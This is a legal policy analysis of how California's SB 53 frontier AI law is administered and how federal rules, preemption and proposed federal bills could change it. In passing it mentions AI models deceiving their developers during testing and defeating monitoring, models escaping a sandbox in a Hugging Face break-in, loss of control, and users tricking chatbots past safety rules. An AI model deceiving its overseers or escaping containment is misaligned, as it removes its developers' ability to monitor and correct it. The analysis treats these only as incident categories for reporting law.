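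Some federal rules would be hard to compare with SB 53. Suppose one covered every theft of model weights, which SB 53 does not, but gave companies 60 days to report. The Legislature did not specify whether broader coverage can make up for a longer deadline. It did find that timely reporting is "essential", which is a good reason to reject the longer deadline. Cal OES should also check whether a federal rule requires urgent notice. The 24-hour duty is in section 22757.13 too, so a developer following a federal rule without such a requirement could argue that it no longer had to warn anybody within a day.

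The condition about catastrophic risk excludes many federal laws. Cal OES probably could not designate the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, for example, because that law is not about the dangers of frontier models.

A developer that switches to a designated federal rule must still publish its transparency reports. If it is a large developer, it must also follow its frontier AI framework and send Cal OES its internal-use summaries. These duties are in section 22757.12, which the designation does not affect.

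Cal OES must revoke a designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions, but SB 53 sets no deadline for doing so. A California agency normally has to allow 45 days for public comment before it repeals a regulation. If a federal agency weakened its rule, developers might be able to follow the weaker version for months, unless Cal OES had designated only the original text or used an emergency procedure.

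It is unclear whether Cal OES has designated any federal rules. A designation would be in a separate regulation, so it would not appear in Counsel Stack's May 2026 copy of section 22757.13.

### When a developer breaks the federal rule

A developer that opts into a designated federal rule and then breaks it has violated SB 53. If a large developer doesn't report an incident to anyone, the California Attorney General can seek a civil penalty without waiting for a federal agency to act. According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to preserve state officials' authority to enforce both federal and state AI protections. Designating a federal rule under SB 53 would already give California's Attorney General a small part of that authority.

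The penalty is less certain if the federal rule requires something that SB 53 does not. Suppose the rule requires developers to keep a model's activity logs for a year after an incident, and a large developer reports on time but deletes the logs. This is a "violation of this chapter", but SB 53 does not penalize every violation. The closest item on its penalty list is failing to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13". The Attorney General could argue that this section now includes the whole federal rule, but the developer seems to have the better argument because it did report the incident. The Attorney General could still try suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which would also be the likely route against a smaller developer.

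### A voluntary federal guidance document

If the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published guidance asking developers to report SB 53's four kinds of incident within ten days, and within 24 hours if lives are in danger, Cal OES could designate it even though no federal law requires companies to follow it. Section 22757.13(h) expressly covers guidance documents and applies to one that "imposes or states" suitable standards. The word "states" would add little if only binding rules qualified.

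A developer could ignore the federal guidance without federal consequence, but once it declared to Cal OES that it would follow the guidance, California could penalize it for failing to do so. The developer could withdraw its declaration and return to SB 53's ordinary rules, though this should not excuse an earlier breach.

Vaguer guidance would not qualify as substantially equivalent to SB 53. For example, a recommendation that developers "consider reporting serious incidents promptly" has no deadline and does not define an incident.

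A secret document would be a poor candidate too. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a framework that federal officials were preparing under a June 2026 executive order. Developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, and the White House said it would keep the framework secret. Access before release is not incident reporting, so the framework as De Mooy describes it would fail the first condition. Even if it also covered incidents, Cal OES would struggle to show the public that an unpublished document was equivalent to SB 53.

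### A federal law that sends nothing to California

The Legislature expressly allowed Cal OES to designate a federal rule that does not require reports to California. De Mooy mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would require the US Department of Commerce to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. If Congress passed a law like this and its standards were strict enough, Cal OES could designate it even if the state received no reports.

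Companies would avoid reporting the same incident twice, but California would lose a lot of information. Cal OES would have nothing to review, so its annual count of reported incidents could fall to zero while incidents continued. The Attorney General would have to enforce a federal duty without seeing the federal filings. He could subpoena a company's copies, but he would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

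Designation is optional, so Cal OES can avoid most of this by waiting to designate the law until the federal agency agrees to share its reports.

### When federal law preempts SB 53

Section 5(e) of SB 53 provides that the act "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." This mostly restates the US Constitution, which already makes valid federal law superior to state law. Congress can preempt a state law by saying so in a statute. A court can also find preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if Congress has regulated the subject so fully that states cannot add their own rules.

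The words "to the extent" mean that federal rules can displace one duty under SB 53 and leave the rest in force. SB 53's provisions are also severable, so a court that strikes down one part should uphold the others if they can work without it.

Section 5(e) might affect when Cal OES can stop administering SB 53. Under article III, section 3.5 of the California Constitution, a state administrative agency cannot refuse to enforce a statute because of federal law until an appellate court has ruled that federal law prohibits enforcement. Cal OES would therefore normally have to keep administering SB 53 while companies argued about preemption in court. It could argue that section 5(e) requires it to stop where federal law preempts the act. A judge might well reject that argument, because it would let the agency decide a question that the Constitution leaves to the courts.

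A federal agency may also be able to displace part of SB 53 without any new law. Under section 5(d), the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. For example, a military contract might forbid a company from telling anyone outside the federal government about incidents on a classified system. The company could not obey the contract and also report those incidents to Cal OES, so the contract would prevail. A contract that only made reporting inconvenient should not be enough. This exception calls for some caution because the company helps negotiate the contract, and California may not be able to read it.

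### A law that preempts only rules on model development

Congress might preempt state rules that target the development of AI models but leave in place general laws and rules on released products. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026, would do this for three years, according to Andy Jung's commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026). The table applies this approach to SB 53, though the exact wording of a law could change the answers.

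| Function | Office | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports of incidents during training or testing | Cal OES | Ends, because the duty concerns development |
| Receiving reports of incidents involving released models | Cal OES | Probably survives |
| Receiving internal-use summaries | Cal OES | Doubtful, because a company may use a model internally while still developing it |
| Receiving reports from the public | Cal OES | Survives, because it places no duty on developers |
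| Publishing annual totals of incidents | Cal OES | Survives, but with fewer incidents to count |
| Seeking SB 53 penalties | Attorney General | Survives only for duties that are still in force |
| Receiving covered employees' disclosures | Attorney General | Probably survives, because the rule concerns employment |
| Suing under general laws | Attorney General | Survives |

Cal OES would lose more than the Attorney General. It would probably lose the right to receive reports of models deceiving their developers during testing, which is the most likely kind of critical safety incident. Many incidents after release would be easier to discover even without reports, because someone outside the company would have been harmed.

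The Attorney General has powers that predate SB 53. The laws behind his November suit against OpenAI apply to every kind of business, so a federal law aimed at AI rules should not end a case like this. OpenAI could still object to a claim that used a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice, because there would be no breach if federal law had displaced the duty.

### What the executive order of December 2025 can do

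On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and directs federal officials to act against state laws that conflict with that policy.

The executive order cannot repeal or suspend SB 53. It directs federal officials, and a state statute remains in force unless a valid federal law overrides it or a court blocks it. The order also tells the President's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws, which would be unnecessary if he could preempt them himself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress itself barred states from regulating prices, routes and services. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines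 That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* says that state laws already in effect, including California's, "remain fully enforceable absent court action."

But the order can put pressure on California. It required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. The list had to include any law that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. Federal officials could try to put SB 53 in that category, although the law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the final order does not mention California's AI laws. WLF reported on 22 June that Commerce had still not published the list.

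States on the list would lose some federal broadband money. Federal agencies must also consider whether they can make other discretionary grants conditional on a state agreeing not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. This is the closest the order comes to stopping SB 53 without a court, but California would have to sign the agreement. The division between the two offices would complicate such a deal, because an agency under the Governor might want the grant, but the separately elected Attorney General decides whether to sue for penalties. Developers would still have to comply with SB 53, because a grant agreement does not amend a statute.

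The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its deadline depends on the Commerce list, so the delay to that list also delayed the commission. The commission mainly regulates communications, and it is doubtful that Congress has given it power over how companies report AI incidents. If a court held that the standard could not preempt state law, Cal OES might still be able to designate the standard under SB 53.

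The order also called for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. The FTC voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement should matter little for SB 53, because SB 53 does not regulate the content of AI output.

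### Whether the Justice Department has challenged SB 53

The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged SB 53 in court as of the end of November 2026. On 9 January, it set up the AI Litigation Task Force that the order required. According to an internal memo reported in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force would challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal.

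The department's first case was against Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April over its law against algorithmic discrimination, and the department joined two weeks later. Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. WLF counts this as the task force's first win. But Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled on the suits, so the case does little to settle whether other state AI laws are constitutional.

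The Justice Department's argument against Colorado's law would not transfer to SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination. The department claimed that Colorado was compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). A claim that SB 53 conflicts with existing federal regulations also looks weak because, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), there is no comprehensive federal AI law.

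Two of xAI's own arguments are more relevant. One is that Colorado was regulating conduct outside the state. A challenger could say the same of SB 53, which also covers models trained outside California. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales despite its large effects on farmers elsewhere.

xAI also objected to compelled speech, which may be the more serious threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could make a similar argument about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that safety procedures are less controversial than opinions about hate speech. Confidential incident reports to Cal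 OES look safer than published frameworks, because governments routinely require companies to report accidents.

The department may also struggle to find a company willing to sue alongside it. xAI did so in Colorado, but according to WLF, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Anthropic has argued that federal preemption should be "construed narrowly." WLF expects the department to face greater difficulties without a private plaintiff.

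Even a successful challenge might stop only one of the two offices. If a court barred the Attorney General from seeking penalties but left the reporting duty in place, developers would still have to send incident reports, and Cal OES would still have to receive and review them. A developer that failed to report would face no SB 53 penalty.

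## The federal administrators proposed in Congress and by the White House

By early December 2026, Congress had not replaced either California office. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the most detailed plan to do so, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which names a different federal administrator.

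Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the next Congress may want a different law.

| Proposal | Administrator | Incident reports | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
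|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Required within 15 days | Suspends laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Required | Bars some state duties; a planned revision would keep stronger ones | In two House committees; revised text not yet public |
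| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Department of Homeland Security, for catastrophic risk | Regular reports on risk | Displaces state rules on catastrophic risk | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | No duty to report | No express override | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
| White House Accord | An office led by Jay Clayton | No legal duty to report | None | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

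### CAISI now and under the draft

CAISI is an office in the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorized it. A future Secretary could therefore rename it again or close it.

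The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would establish CAISI by statute and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law. CAISI could also charge fees to large frontier developers and their auditors. It could pay technical experts as much as the Vice President earns, which might help it compete with AI companies for staff.

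The money would have to cover the 27 duties the draft gives the director, including testing foreign models, detecting synthetic images and setting minimum standards for scientific training data. Most of these duties involve research or voluntary guidelines. Receiving mandatory incident reports would be new for CAISI, and companies that now share information freely might become more careful.

To reassure companies, one clause bars federal, state and local governments from using information to "regulate an activity of such entity" if the company gave it to CAISI under the center's list of duties. But those duties include reviewing audits and referring problems to the US Attorney General, so a company could argue that the clause makes its audit results unusable. A court would probably try to limit the clause to information that companies had volunteered. Incident reports come under a different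 section, so the clause does not seem to protect them.

### What developers would report, and to whom

The draft copies much of SB 53's reporting procedure, but its definition of a critical safety incident is far broader. It covers three events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or copying of them;
- a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures;
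- loss of control of a model.

None of these requires an injury. A developer would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had used them. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified, because the models escaped the sandbox meant to contain them. A model's deception of its developer would count as a failure of risk mitigation if it defeated the company's monitoring, though deception is not a separate item.

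The definition may be too broad. Users constantly trick chatbots into ignoring safety rules, and each instance is arguably a failure of the chatbot's risk-mitigation measures. The director must review every report from a developer, so CAISI could spend its time on trivial ones. The Commerce Department could make rules about the form and quality of reports, but it probably could not rewrite the statute's definition.

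Fewer companies would have to report under the federal draft than under SB 53. Under SB 53, any company that passes the computing threshold is a frontier developer, while the draft also requires more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with less revenue than that would not have to file federal reports.

A frontier developer would have to report an incident to CAISI's director within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, implies that the urgent report would also go to CAISI, but the draft's text does not require this.

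The 15-day duty to report to CAISI applies "except as provided" in the paragraph on imminent danger, so a developer could argue that once it has called the police, it doesn't have to report the incident to CAISI at all. On that reading, CAISI would learn of ordinary incidents but might not learn of the most dangerous ones. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and adding one sentence to the bill would fix it.

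Under the draft, developers would have to report incidents only to the director, although Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that incidents would go to "federal and state regulators". State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies, but this depends on Commerce Department regulations, for which the draft sets no deadline. The urgent reports might not reach the attorneys general, because the right to copies covers reports "submitted to the Director".

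Large developers would also send CAISI confidential reports about catastrophic risk from using their own models, much like SB 53's internal-use summaries. The draft does not specify how often the federal reports are due.

### Licensed auditors

The draft's largest addition to SB 53's approach is the independent audit, which California's Legislature had dropped. Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

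The auditor would check whether the developer was following the law and its own framework. It would also judge whether the framework was good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," a standard SB 53 does not have. The draft defines acceptable mitigation as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

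The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer gives the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. The auditor sends its findings and recommended corrections to CAISI.
3. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer sends CAISI its own report, including what it plans to change and the auditor's opinion of those plans.
4. If new information later undermines a favourable finding, the auditor must tell CAISI within seven days, and the developer has another seven days to respond.

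If an auditor decides that a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the matter within seven days to the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have opted in. CAISI could order extra audits after an incident.

A developer could face penalties for refusing to hire an auditor, blocking the auditor's access, failing to keep records, or misleading CAISI about the results, but not merely because the auditor judged its protections inadequate. The draft requires the developer to describe the corrections it has made, "if any", and gives CAISI no power to stop a release. CAISI would learn that a model was dangerous and could recommend action, but the company would decide whether to act.

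Auditors would have broad immunity if a model they had checked caused a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over a death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the developer pays the auditor, and the threat of a lawsuit is one of the usual reasons an auditor resists a client. The draft relies on licensing instead. CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence or if the models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard.

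### Who could sue

CAISI would receive the reports but, like California's Office of Emergency Services, could not sue or fine a developer. The US Attorney General could sue any frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and could ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who had opted in could do the same.

The daily count would raise the maximum penalty from $1 million to $9 million in the earlier example of a report that arrived nine days late. The penalties would also apply to frontier developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million, which must send reports under SB 53 but face no penalty for failing to do so.

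In one respect the draft is weaker. Its ban on false statements covers only what a developer knowingly misstates in the report it publishes with a new model. SB 53's ban also reaches speeches, press releases and other statements about catastrophic risk. (A lie to CAISI itself could still be a crime under the general federal law on false statements.)

The US Attorney General would have priority over the states. A state attorney general would normally have to send advance notice and a copy of the complaint to the US Attorney General, who could join the case. If the federal government sued first, the states could not sue the same company over the same violations while that case was pending. If it sued after a state had, the court would have to pause the state's case. A state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

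This avoids two courts hearing the same dispute. It also lets a federal administration friendly to a company file a weak case and settle it cheaply, and a binding settlement might then prevent California from continuing. Under SB 53, Bonta could not lose control of a case this way.

### What the public and employees would get

From 1 January 2028, CAISI's director would send Congress and the President an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents CAISI had reviewed. The wording and exclusions closely follow SB 53. Because the definition of an incident is broader, the report should combine many more incidents than California's and might be more informative. CAISI would also publish periodic summaries of audit findings. Developers would continue to post their frameworks and transparency reports online.

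The audit reports are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the draft has no express exemption for incident reports. Under the draft, the director must keep incident reports confidential and limit access to them. An existing exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of their content, though a journalist could challenge that in court.

The draft would protect somewhat more workers than SB 53 does, because it covers contractors and former workers as well as current staff. An outside specialist hired to attack a model, for example, would be protected when reporting a violation. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the US Department of Labor and could go to court if the department took more than 180 days. Successful complainants would get double back pay. Unlike SB 53, the draft would not require any office to publish a yearly report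 on employees' disclosures.

### What would happen to California's two offices

The draft gives Cal OES no role. Attorney General Bonta could opt in, and he would then receive incident reports directly from the federal government. Cal OES would have to ask him for them, which is the reverse of the present arrangement. California might be able to pass a law requiring him to share them, because the draft preserves state laws that support an attorney general's work under it, including rules on handling the information. The federal regulations could still restrict what he shared.

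It is harder to determine how much of SB 53 would remain. The draft would stop states from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, including laws already in force. It would still allow general laws, as well as rules on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment.

The draft would suspend SB 53's duties during training but would probably leave in force those that apply once a model is released, including the duty to publish a transparency report. Published descriptions of its effect conflict, and neither quite fits the text. A question-and-answer document from Trahan's office described frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", according to Tech Times, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state frontier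 laws.

Internal use is less certain because the draft contains two definitions of "deploy". For most purposes, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but in the section on state laws it means only making the model "available for use". A company that lets its own engineers use a model has arguably deployed it in that second sense. If so, California could keep requiring internal-use summaries. The company would answer that Congress had given this subject to CAISI. That is a reasonable argument about the draft's purpose, but its wording favours California.

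The dates could also leave a gap in reporting. The suspension of state laws has no start date, so it would begin on enactment, while CAISI would have 180 days to open its reporting channel and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If a model escaped its developer's control in training during those first months, the company might not have to report it to California or the federal government, unless the danger was urgent enough to require the 24-hour notice.

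The reporting rules, the audits, the suspension and CAISI's statutory authority would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The first audit might not come until a year after enactment, so the audit system might operate for only about two years. After the expiration, SB 53 would apply in full again, assuming that California had not repealed it and Cal OES still had the staff to administer it.

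### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill takes up only the frontier-model part of the June draft.

The FRONTIER Act's main administrator would be an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), this official would receive incident reports, license auditors and make regulations. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to start or complete rules on the minimum content of a frontier AI framework, the oversight of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant.

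Minimum requirements would make it harder for companies to write vague frameworks. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law covers.

The bill would grant stronger powers than the June draft. According to BillTrack50's summary, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Auditors would continually assess "very large frontier developers", a new category for companies with the highest revenue and development spending.

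As introduced, the bill would threaten SB 53 more than the June draft would. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those subjects include most of what SB 53 requires before and after a model's release. The word "new" could refer only to duties that states create after the federal law passes, which would spare SB 53, or to any duty beyond the federal ones. The sponsors want a uniform national standard, which favours the second reading.

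Trahan changed her approach on 19 November, after the election, when her office published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", meaning that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. The full text was still not public on 29 November.

Under a federal floor, somebody would have to decide which law was more protective. Suppose the federal law required reports of stolen weights, which SB 53 does not, while California required something extra from a smaller developer. If a court compared the laws as a whole, all of SB 53 might be preempted or all of it might survive. If it compared them provision by provision, Cal OES could lose the reports that the federal government already received and keep the rest. The revised text will need to settle how the laws are compared.

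### Other bills that name an administrator

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026. It covers many subjects, including children's online safety and copyright. To address catastrophic risk, it would require large frontier developers to adopt protective measures and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would displace state rules on how frontier developers manage that risk, so Cal OES would lose most of its work under SB 53. State attorneys general would gain the power to sue AI developers over harm from defective products.

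Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would have the Department of Energy run a program to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Developers could not release a model without taking part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

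Under this program, the department would look for dangers mainly by testing models, so the bill does not create an incident reporting system like SB 53's. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, far more than Cal OES can request. It would also report to Congress on a permanent oversight system. The bill does not expressly override state law, so both California offices could continue their work. Congress has not passed the bill.

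A smaller bill, H.R. 9333, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems, in consultation with the federal cybersecurity agency. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the program would support common definitions and a national database. It could help outside researchers compare failures across companies, but developers could choose not to report embarrassing incidents.

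### The White House Accord

President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments to a regulator. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, use outside auditors and put a board committee in charge of oversight. A few days later, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

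Because the accord is not a statute, it creates no legal duty to report an incident, and Clayton's office cannot fine a company for breaking its promises. The accord also does not affect SB 53, so the same six companies must still report to Cal OES if they qualify as frontier developers. Clayton might persuade a company to tell him about an incident that falls below California's threshold, but the company could refuse.

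The commitments could gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely advertised that it was following the accord, a state attorney general might sue under a general law against deceptive business practices, which would apply in the same way to any other public promise.

### Why the sponsors want a federal administrator

The sponsors mainly argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. The June draft describes AI development as a matter of national economic importance and international competition that needs "uniform Federal oversight." Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, warned against falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws," according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

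Trahan, by contrast, wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the bill, according to LawAI. A model's ability to attack computer networks anywhere is a good reason to have a national administrator, because California has no authority over most of the possible victims and little access to classified intelligence about the attackers.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and only a few companies have to comply with frontier laws like SB 53, so removing those laws would probably account for very little of the saving.

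Matt Schruers, who leads the association, made a related argument at a debate on 1 December, saying that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair concern about laws on age verification or consumer products, but it is less relevant to a law whose duties begin at 10^26 computing operations.

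### Objections to replacing state authority

The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, objected to the June draft as soon as it appeared. Its president, Liz Shuler, welcomed serious efforts to regulate dangerous AI but said that tying states' hands was "not acceptable". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement published by MeriTalk that state lawmakers had acted as a backstop for 20 years while Congress stalled. A House Democratic commission on AI also rejected the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

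Carson's argument has some force because the federal duties would expire after three years and Congress might not renew them. The suspension would expire too, so California would get its powers back, but by then Cal OES might have lost the staff and experience to use them.

State lawmakers were more worried about the courts. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the suspension to attack state laws. This fear is reasonable because the line between development and deployment is unclear. A developer could challenge each SB 53 duty in turn, and a judge might block the duty for much of the three years while the case was pending.

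One of the signers, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had proposed a state law much like SB 53, with incident reports due within 15 days. The White House called his bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate. At the December debate he described three years as "a lifetime in AI". But he also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Those are the risks SB 53 addresses, so his position supports a federal administrator more than his opposition to the draft suggests.

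Sacha Haworth, who leads the Tech Oversight Project, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and that it offered nothing in return. Her first point is accurate for model development, where states could not add stricter rules. Her claim that the draft offered nothing is hard to reconcile with its audits, broader definition of an incident and daily penalties, none of which California has.

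Trahan's November revision addresses the point about a ceiling. Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued at the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. His approach would leave Cal OES and the Attorney General in place alongside a federal administrator, and developers would report some incidents twice. Industry groups may decide that such a floor gives them too little uniformity to be worth supporting.

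## State and federal administration compared

California may rewrite SB 53 before any federal administrator is ready to take over from the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General. A fair comparison therefore has to include the state's plans as well as its current practice.

### The September order and the auditor laws

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes in state law by 16 November. According to CalMatters, he wanted advice on external safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on the frontier AI frameworks that SB 53 requires, an emergency "kill switch", and reporting for a wider range of loss-of-control incidents.

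The order is in force, but it gives neither agency any new power over developers. A governor can tell his agencies to study a problem or work faster, but only the Legislature can amend SB 53, and the Attorney General decides whom to sue independently of the Governor.

Newsom rejected a kill switch requirement in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047. The idea still seemed abandoned in mid-2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained such a requirement. Within months, the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents renewed interest in the idea.

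The order also told state agencies to speed up their work on two laws that Newsom had recently signed. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires a company to use an auditor.

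It is less clear which office will run these programs, and CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* does not name one. A California Assembly analysis, apparently of SB 813, describes the Business, Consumer Services, and Housing Agency and the California Board of Accountancy as part of existing law. This suggests that lawmakers saw AI auditing as a profession to license, like accountancy. If so, neither Cal OES nor the Attorney General would be the natural administrator.

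### What California proposed in November

The Government Operations Agency wrote the 85-page report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November, and everything in it is still a proposal.

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety rules. Under the November report, the state would set baseline standards instead. The Governor of California says that "all AI companies" would have to follow them. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, instead describes duties for major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to settle which companies are covered, because rules written for a company that trains frontier models could overwhelm a ten-person start-up. Both accounts have the state setting the standards, but neither names an office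 to do it.

Developers would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Cal OES would presumably still receive the reports. A company often knows little after two days, so these reports would be early warnings, and the state would need a second report to learn the cause.

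Independent testing would become mandatory throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs." The report therefore suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies would not choose their own. Under the Great American AI Act, by contrast, the developer hires the auditor.

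The most drastic proposal is an emergency shutdown order, which would let state officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

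The published accounts do not specify which office would order a shutdown. Cal OES would be a poor choice if it also had to investigate afterwards, since it would be judging its own decision. Whichever office holds the shutdown power would need information quickly, so the power depends on the shorter reporting deadline.

A shutdown order could also conflict with federal interests. If the military relied on the model, the federal government would probably argue that California could not shut it down. SB 53 already makes an exception where it conflicts with a federal contract, and the Legislature would have to decide whether to extend that exception to shutdown orders.

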